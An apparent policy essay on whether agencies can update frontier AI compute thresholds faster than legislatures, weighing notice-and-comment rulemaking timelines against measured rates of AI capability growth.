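# Can Agency Rulemaking Keep Pace with Frontier AI?

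## The claim that agencies can keep up with AI

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence in the United States apply to few developers and usually identify them by a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first such state law. Its text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold is a proxy for danger, because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.

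If that link weakens, someone has to change the threshold. The link can weaken because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, or because so many ordinary models exceed the threshold that a regulator learns very little from knowing that one has.

In California only the Legislature can do that. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but any change requires a new law. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. New York has been more willing to delegate. Its RAISE Act, finalized in March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE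 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

People who want an agency to hold the number often give speed as the reason.

### Statutes, agencies and thresholds

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. At the federal level, both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. An agency is a government body, such as the Department of Commerce, that carries out statutes. It can write rules, also called regulations, only where a statute gives it that power, and only within the limits the statute sets. A rule within those limits binds companies much as a statute does. An agency can also issue guidance, which explains how it reads the law or recommends good practice but creates no new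 duties.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the ordinary procedure for federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking.

A legislature can let an agency update part of a definition and keep control of the rest. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, took this approach. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the bill's final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A state agency could eventually have changed the operations threshold, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required another bill.

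Regulators have to decide which companies carry which duties, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that the governor set up after vetoing SB 1047, treats numerical thresholds as a standard way to do so. A threshold can spare small firms the cost of compliance. If the threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, a developer can also estimate the figure before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this ease of early identification as the main reason that AI laws rely on compute thresholds, despite fair criticism of them.

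The weakness of a compute threshold is that it tracks risk, which is what lawmakers care about, only indirectly. Computation is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. A risk threshold is any legal line that sets who has duties or what level of risk is acceptable, and other kinds can track risk more closely. For instance, a law could refer to what a model can do. But capability is much harder to measure than computation, and usually nobody can measure it until training is over.

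### The argument from speed

Spelled out, the case for giving the threshold to an agency (the agility claim, for short) runs as follows:

1. AI capability changes enough that a risk threshold goes stale.
2. An agency can revise the threshold sooner than a legislature can.
3. The revision takes effect and survives in court.
4. It arrives early enough to matter.

Therefore an agency, and not a legislature, should hold the threshold.

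Few people dispute that thresholds become outdated. They can come to cover too many models, or miss capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, as its median forecast, that 81 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028, so a threshold meant for a handful of models would cover dozens. Some capable models also fall below the threshold, because a developer can make a model more capable without adding to its training total by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to this computation, which is called inference.

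Lowering a threshold is harder for an agency than raising one, because it imposes duties on more companies, and they might sue. Companies freed from duties by a higher threshold are unlikely to challenge the change.

Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, give the clearest statement that agencies are quicker than Congress. They argue that opponents have more opportunities to block legislation than agency rules, so agencies "can update those rules more quickly and easily than Congress can amend laws". Bullock makes the case again with Christoph Winter in *Radical Optionality* (2026), which urges governments to build the capacity to regulate AI before they need it. It recommends leaving the definition of "frontier model" to an agency that updates it regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes pausing AI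 development at set levels of computation, also calls for regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly.

Winter and Bullock's main example is SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill's threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months of passage, and lowering it would have taken another bill. Winter and Bullock write that an agency could have responded much more quickly.

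Perhaps an agency could keep up, but SB 1047 is an awkward example. The bill let an agency set one part of the definition, the number of operations, but that part could not have changed in January 2025 either. The text fixed it at 10^26 until January 2027, or longer if the agency had not adopted a regulation by then. Delegation permits an agency to act, but how soon it acts depends on the terms of the delegation and the steps that must follow.

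### Doubts about the argument

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that a regulator could update the training-computation trigger, but doubt that this would solve much. One difficulty is deciding what to count, such as the computation used to produce synthetic training data, the part of a failed training run that a developer has to repeat, or all the computation of a model that keeps learning after release. They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. If capability comes increasingly from sources other than training computation, the trigger will be a poor proxy even if the regulator updates it promptly and expertly. They would rather tie duties to a company's spending, a trigger they expect to need fewer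 changes.

This objection would hold even if rulemaking took a week. It is strongest where the agency may change only the number, because the agency may then revise the wrong quantity on time. A broader delegation would let the agency also change what the law counts, but it carries a legal risk, as Bullock and colleagues themselves explain. Courts now look for clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency decide a question of great economic or political significance, so an agency that uses a broad power to choose the right quantity may lose in court.

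Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, doubts that agencies can move quickly. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than law can adapt. Lawmakers then have to choose between acting before they have the facts and not acting at all. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds an older worry, known as "ossification", that Congress, presidents and courts have over the decades required so many analyses and reviews that agencies struggle to finish rules, or avoid starting them. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, and let judges apply it to new facts. He argues that when facts change faster than Congress or agencies can react, courts interpreting broad language will typically be more responsive than legislatures.

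One of Dickinson's own case studies makes that hard to accept as a claim about speed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from the 1980s, makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Dickinson fairly presents it as a warning about statutes that target a technology, but it also shows how long courts can take. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about whether the phrase covered people who misused information they were allowed to see, and the Supreme Court settled the point only in 2021. Courts also have to wait for somebody to bring a case, often after the harm has happened. A general standard of reasonable care is little help to a developer who wants to know before a training run which duties apply.

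### Faster than a legislature, or fast enough

The agility claim combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The comparative claim is that agencies revise thresholds faster than legislatures do. The absolute claim is that they revise them fast enough to keep up with AI.

The revision delay is the time from when a threshold stops tracking the risk to when a corrected one binds developers. The comparative claim is that this delay is shorter for an agency than for a legislature. The absolute claim is that the agency's delay is short enough for the correction to still be effective. Neither claim implies the other. An agency that takes two years is faster than a legislature that takes four, but it is still too slow if the correction is needed within one.

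If a measured capability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) during a delay of *D* months. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling time is six months. The capability then grows by a factor of 256 during a four-year delay and by a factor of 16 during a two-year delay. Halving the delay helps a great deal, but the corrected threshold is still out of date by a factor of 16 unless its drafters allowed for further growth.

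The size of *L* depends on what the threshold triggers. A threshold that determines who must publish a safety plan can probably be a year late without disaster, but there is much less room for delay when it determines which models the government must examine before release.

People often use evidence for one claim to support the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. This is evidence against legislatures keeping up, but not direct evidence about agencies, which might be a little or a lot faster. On the absolute claim, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts about the future of European AI governance. About 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI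 development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate over the next decade. These opinions give the pessimistic view some support, but they concern government as a whole, mostly in Europe, and don't measure any agency's speed.

If only the comparative claim is true, an agency may still be the better place for the threshold, depending on whether the time saved outweighs the drawbacks of delegation. Winter and Bullock grant that the public generally sees agencies as less accountable than legislatures, and that skipping public comment to save time removes one of the few chances outsiders have to influence a rule. Lawmakers also could not assume that delegation would keep the law current, so they would need a threshold that works tolerably well even when it is out of date.

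Revising a rule can also be quicker than writing the first one. An agency writing its first rule under a new statute may have to hire staff, settle definitions and build a reporting system, while an agency revising that rule may only have to change one figure and defend the change. But a revision may lack the deadline and political attention that pushed the first rule through. Amending a number is likewise a smaller task for a legislature than passing a "major" act, so a fair test compares an agency's revision with a legislature's amendment.

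### Where the time goes

Suppose a federal agency is responsible for the 10^26-operation threshold, and the threshold has just stopped tracking the risk. The first delay is in recognizing the problem. Someone has to notice it and then convince the people in charge, which is slow when developers hold much of the relevant information and, as Bengio and colleagues put it, evidence on AI's risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". California's yearly recommendations address only this stage.

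To draft the rule, staff then have to choose a new figure, explain it, estimate its costs and prepare for a possible lawsuit. Dickinson, drawing on the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, describes agency lawyers reshaping proposals to suit the judges they expect to face.

If the rule is "significant", a category that Executive Order 12866 defines by cost, novelty or effect on other agencies, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews it, which typically adds several months. The public then comments on the proposal, and the agency has to answer the comments before it issues a final rule. The final rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days after it is issued, but the FRONTIER Act would make that wait at least 180 days for a change to the Act's thresholds.

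Litigation comes last, and it may not add to the delay, because a rule can stay in force while a court considers a challenge. Litigation causes further delay if the court suspends the rule, or if it sets the rule aside and the agency has to start again.

An agency can shorten this process by skipping notice and comment for "good cause", an APA exception for cases where the procedure is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress can also set deadlines or write a shorter procedure into the statute. These measures do little to reduce the time it takes to recognize a problem, which delays legislatures as well as agencies. Any speed advantage an agency has over a legislature must come mainly from the later stages, where it goes through review, comment and waiting periods instead of committees, floor votes and a signature.

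Estimates of how long rulemaking takes often leave out some of these stages. Bullock and colleagues, for example, estimate that notice and comment takes several months to several years, counting from the start of that process to the publication of the final rule. The revision delay starts earlier, when the threshold becomes outdated, and ends later, when the new one becomes binding.

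## How fast frontier AI capability changes

A two-year delay in correcting a threshold does little harm if AI barely changes in that time. The agility claim therefore depends on how quickly the best models become more capable. No single number captures this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure, which uses hours of human work as its unit.

### Task length as a measure of capability

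METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. This doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

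METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

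P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A horizon averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

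The first version of the plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), which released a larger set of tasks in January. Growth has been faster since 2023. The doubling time for that period was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November 2026. The earlier plot had shown a doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A reasonable figure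 for the doubling time is four months for the recent pace and seven months for the longer record.

METR's estimate of the horizon for any one recent model is much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to test on people. In January METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

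Errors in the horizons do not carry over fully to the doubling time. If METR overstates every horizon by the same factor, the line on the plot moves up but its slope, and so the doubling time, stays the same. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

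Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

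### Other measures of the pace

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. The first reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, o1-mini, scored about 137, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The latter score is above the trend, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that it is only one data point.

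Epoch's index rises in a straight line, so it has no doubling time. This is compatible with METR's exponential trend, just as a sound's decibel level can rise steadily while its power multiplies. But "64 times more capable" can describe task length, not AI capability in general, and the same progress might be 28 points on Epoch's index. The two scales match more closely on timing. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures from about 2024, including METR's, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

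The 10^26 thresholds are based on training computation, which is an input to capability. For leading language models, training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, or a doubling time between just under five months and six months.

Individual tests show the change more concretely. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by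 the end of 2026. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September.

The most relevant example for risk thresholds comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, a model compromised the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The test had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to attack. Still, a regulator who started revising a threshold after the April result would have had eight months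 before models compromised the hardest network.

### Stale in two directions

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones at the same time.

A fixed computation threshold misses dangerous models because better algorithms, data and training techniques, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks, keep lowering the computation needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. These estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because Gundlach's team worked from the prices of using models, while Epoch's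 figure concerns training.

If Epoch's rate holds and a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train when a law sets its threshold there, training it would take about 1.25 × 10^25 operations two years later, an eighth as much, and about 1.6 × 10^24 after four years. A developer could then train a model with the capability the law was meant to cover and stay far below the threshold.

Computation used at inference, which training totals leave out, widens the gap between training compute and capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and that extra computation at inference has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model that falls below a training-compute threshold can therefore become more capable later, when it is run with more computation.

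That extra time is also getting cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured a faster fall across five benchmarks, about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $100,000 to produce today would cost about $600 in two years.

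Capabilities that once needed a frontier model can spread quickly. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked without human help in an isolated test environment. Such attacks used to require considerable time and expertise, or special access to frontier models.

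Cheaper computation also brings ordinary models over regulatory thresholds. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch. If that continues, the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations will cost less than half as much in two years and about a fifth as much in four. Developers have also been spending more. The largest known training run in Epoch's records by July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold. At the current growth rate, the largest training runs grow fivefold in a year. Models pass lower thresholds sooner, and by June 2025 more than 30 publicly announced models had passed 10^25 operations, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference that draws on Epoch's counts.

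These failures need opposite corrections. A regulator has to lower the threshold to catch efficient models and raise it to release ordinary ones. No single threshold does both, however quickly the regulator can change it. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. That would deal with crowding but leave the more dangerous failure, missing efficient models, to Congress.

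### What a delay costs

With a revision delay of *L* months and a doubling time of *d* months, the growth factor is 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L*/*d* is the number of doublings. At METR's recent and longer-run doubling times, the task horizon would grow as follows:

| Revision delay (*L*) | Doublings, *d* = 4 | Growth, *d* = 4 | Doublings, *d* = 7 | Growth, *d* = 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
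| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 48 months | 12 | 4,096 times | 6.9 | 116 times |

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. From that starting point, the leading model's horizon after a one-year delay would be 96 hours (more than two working weeks) at the faster rate and about 39 hours at the slower one. The four-year figures are much less certain because they depend on one rate holding for four years and are far beyond any task length METR has been able to test.

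Growth in capability during the delay depends only on the ratio of the delay, *L*, to the doubling time, *d*. A two-year delay with a four-month doubling time allows six doublings, as does a delay of three and a half years with a seven-month doubling time. An agency can therefore become faster and still fall further behind, if the doubling time shrinks by a larger proportion than the delay. Halving the delay reduces the growth factor to its square root, from 4,096 to 64 if the delay spans twelve doublings, but only from 8 to 2.8 if it spans three.

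The same formula works for training computation. At fivefold a year, the largest training run grows 25-fold in two years and 625-fold in four.

### How far to trust the trend

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, but harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, how well the targets defend themselves and whether the developer's safeguards hold. A 64-fold longer task horizon therefore does not make AI 64 times as dangerous. Danger may change little for a long while and then jump when models can complete some kind of attack. A long delay might do no harm, or the jump might happen during it, and a regulator cannot tell which from the growth factor alone.

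AI models also perform less well on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this point with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. The gap in level matters less here because, as ErnestScribbler's analysis shows, a constant gap doesn't change the doubling time. Slower growth would matter a great deal, because *d* would be longer and capability would change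 less during a delay. But four months at one company is a short record for estimating a growth rate.

How much weight Naam's evidence deserves depends on the risk. Research inside a company involves a lot of unstated context and judgment, which benchmarks leave out. Breaking into a computer system is more like a benchmark task, because the attacker can tell whether it worked. An attacker who can try many times may also accept a success rate well below 80%. The faster benchmark trend is therefore the better guide for a threshold meant to catch models that are dangerous in cybersecurity, but a poorer one for risks that depend on AI running whole organisations.

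Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. One reason to expect slowing is that developers have increased training computation partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Chip supply is another reason. The computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for the largest training runs, and the leading companies have made up the difference by expanding their capacity faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI argues that once these companies hold a much larger share of all AI computation, their growth will depend more directly on total production. Even if growth in training computation slowed to 2.5-fold a year, training computation would still increase about sixfold during a two-year delay.

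The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps to build AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's study of this at Anthropic, which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

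In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar one-time speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up later. The faster pace would then be real, but it wouldn't be a sign of further acceleration. Further acceleration would matter a lot to a regulator. If the doubling time of task horizons fell from four months to two, they would grow 64-fold during a one-year delay instead of eightfold.

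Lawmakers can allow for growth by setting a threshold with a margin. A margin of a factor *M* lasts *d* × log₂ *M* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months, so a tenfold margin lasts about 13 months if the doubling time is four months and 23 months if it is seven. Each further factor of ten adds only the same time again. A compute threshold set ten times lower, so that it still catches dangerous models after algorithms improve, also covers many more ordinary models from the first day.

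The drafters need a forecast to choose the margin, and recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

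## Notice and comment: the steps and how long they take

A federal agency would normally correct an outdated AI threshold through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under Section 553 of the APA, which sets out the procedure, an agency with a draft ready could finish in under three months. In practice, a typical rule takes about a year from proposal to final version, and the agency has often spent at least that long preparing the proposal.

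### What the law requires

Section 553 starts with the proposal, but agencies start work earlier. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, an agency first learns of a problem from a statute, a petition or its own staff. Staff then gather information and write a paper that sets out the options for their managers. Officials told GAO that this work has no fixed length and is sometimes a major part of the rulemaking process.

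An agency that is unsure how to regulate can also publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking to ask the public for information before it proposes a rule. An AI regulator might use this optional step to ask developers which computation should count toward a new threshold.

Staff then draft the rule and a preamble explaining it. Two other statutes add work at this stage. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to examine how a rule would affect small businesses and other small entities. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to take comments and get approval from the White House budget office before they demand new information from the public. Most of the 139 major rules that GAO reviewed triggered both acts, and officials singled out these two as taking significant resources. For an AI threshold, the small-business analysis might be short, since few small firms can afford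 a training run of 10^26 operations. The paperwork analysis would be harder to avoid if companies above the threshold had to file reports.

If the rule is significant, OIRA reviews it before the agency publishes the proposal, and again before the final rule.

The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and states its legal authority and the substance of the rule. Courts have read further duties into the sparse text of section 553. *How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne 2025) lists several, including a duty to disclose the technical studies and data behind a proposal. That could be awkward for a regulator whose best evidence is a developer's confidential test results.

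Section 553 also sets no length for the comment period. The Supreme Court has described 30 days as the minimum. Executive orders since the Clinton administration have treated 60 days as normal, although agencies aren't legally required to allow that long. Complex rules may get 180 days or more. Some courts ask whether the public had a meaningful opportunity to comment rather than counting days, so 30 days may not satisfy them for a complicated rule.

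After the comment period closes, the agency must respond to the significant comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin 2025) calls this a familiar principle of administrative law, but it too comes from the courts, not the express words of the APA. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the comments persuade the agency to do something that readers of the proposal could not have foreseen, it must publish a new proposal and take comments again. For example, an agency that proposed raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations could probably settle on 5 × 10^26, but it probably could not switch to a threshold based on company spending, even if the comments convinced it that spending was the better measure.

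The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Section 553 waives this wait for rules that relieve a restriction, such as one that raises a threshold. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule (generally one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more) has to wait 60 days so that Congress can consider it. In 2026 GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services sometimes started counting the 60 days when a rule went on public display, before official publication, because its longest rules can take weeks to process for publication.

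### The shortest lawful calendar

Suppose an agency has its draft ready and publishes the proposal on 1 January. Comments close on 31 January. If staff can answer them in two weeks, the agency publishes the final rule on 14 February and it takes effect for developers on 16 March, 74 days after the proposal. A major rule would take effect on 15 April. If task horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in 74 days, which a regulator could tolerate.

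This calendar leaves out everything that happens before the proposal, as well as OIRA's reviews of significant rules, which can generally take up to 90 days each. It also assumes the statute adds no time. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait would move the effective date to mid-August, more than seven months after the proposal, even for a rule raising the threshold, which section 553 would let take effect immediately. By then, task horizons would have multiplied by about 3.6 at the faster growth rate, or doubled at the slower one.

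Agencies sometimes come close to the minimum. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites an efficiency standard for washing machines from the end of the Clinton administration. The agency proposed it on 5 October 2000 and published the final version on 12 January 2001. But the rulemaking had begun before 2000, so the agency had done much of the work before those 14 weeks started.

### How long rules take in practice

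Researchers have timed rules from different starting points. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), a study of the Interior Department by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, counts from the published proposal. So do their government-wide study, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?*, and *Regulatory Velocity*, a page on law professor Andrew Leahey's website with figures from early 2026.

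Two other counts start when a rule first appears in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress. They are *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more protective rules. GAO's count starts earliest, using the agencies' best estimates of when they began work.

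| Source | Rules | Count starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Regulatory Review | All agencies, data from 1983 | Proposal | Median 12 months, mean 18 |
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal | About 65% within one year, 90% within two |
| frtracker.app | 100 recent rules | Proposal | Median 168 days, mean 206 |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda listing | Median 401 days |
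| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, over 20 years | First agenda listing | Mean 2.4 years |
| GAO | 16 rules, 2006–2008 | Start of work | Mean just over 4 years |

The most recent figures show the shortest times, but they are weak evidence that rulemaking has sped up. Leahey's site is still a test version, and its sample is small compared with the more than 2,000 final regulations that GAO says agencies publish each year, though many of those never had a matching proposal. The government-wide study is a better guide. Its annual median was ten months in 1987 and stayed between nine and thirteen months for the next twenty years.

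### Why the figures disagree

Much of the spread comes from when the count starts. GAO's 16 rules took between about half a year and nearly five years from the proposal, and between about one year and nearly fourteen from the start of work. For most of them, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything after it. A threshold revision that takes a year from the proposal may therefore take two or more from the day an agency decides to act.

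Cato and Public Citizen both count from the agenda listing and look at rules of about the same economic size, so their results probably differ mainly because Cato reports a median and Public Citizen a mean. Of Cato's 361 rules, 40 took more than five years, and six of those took more than ten. Such rules pull up a mean but barely affect a median. The Cato sample also includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal and before any agenda listing. Without them, the median rises from 401 days to 440. The two studies also cover different periods. Public Citizen found that the economically significant rules finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, a record at the time, and those finished in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8.

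For a legislator deciding whether to delegate, the median is the better guide to how long an ordinary revision will take. But 46.3% of the rules Cato studied took less than a year and 11% took more than five, and nobody can be sure in advance how long an AI rule will take.

The time a rule takes also varies widely by agency. GAO studied four rules from each of four agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules OIRA did not then review, averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seven. GAO's four-year average is the average of these figures, so a different choice of agencies would have changed it, and GAO warned that the sample was not representative. In the government-wide study, the median time after the proposal ranged from three months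 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to 24 months at the FDA. Public Citizen's extreme case is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose economically significant rules averaged 12.5 years and whose silica dust standard took more than 19.

An AI regulator that was only adjusting a number in an established scheme may be more comparable to NOAA, which regulates fishing among other things, than to an agency writing a new drug-labelling rule. But a change that doubled the number of companies with duties would not be routine for those companies. Officials told GAO that rules on complex or novel subjects usually take longer than routine ones, although complexity did not explain most of the variation among GAO's 16 cases.

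Controversy seems to affect how long a rule takes more than any single procedural step does. In *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?*, published in The Regulatory Review, Sam Batkins split the same 361 rules by whether the agency had extended the comment period. The 88 rules with an extension took an average of 1,133 days and a median of 795, while the rest took a median of 351. An extra 30 to 60 days for comments cannot explain the 444-day gap between the medians, and Batkins sees the extension as a sign of a contested or expensive rule.

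Public Citizen found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, about twice as long as those without one, and 4.7 years if they also needed a full small-business analysis. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that the advance notice may slow a rule down or just be a sign that the rule was going to be difficult. An agency regulating AI therefore can't count on saving two years by skipping the advance notice.

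Some delay is deliberate. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), a study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, found that agencies hurry to finish rules when the political climate favors them and wait when it doesn't. In an example of hurry from the Cato article, agencies had finished 61 major rules by the end of 2012 under the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and the Affordable Care Act, both passed in 2010. An administration that cares about an AI threshold might also revise it quickly, while one that doesn't could leave the old number in place for years without formally deciding anything.

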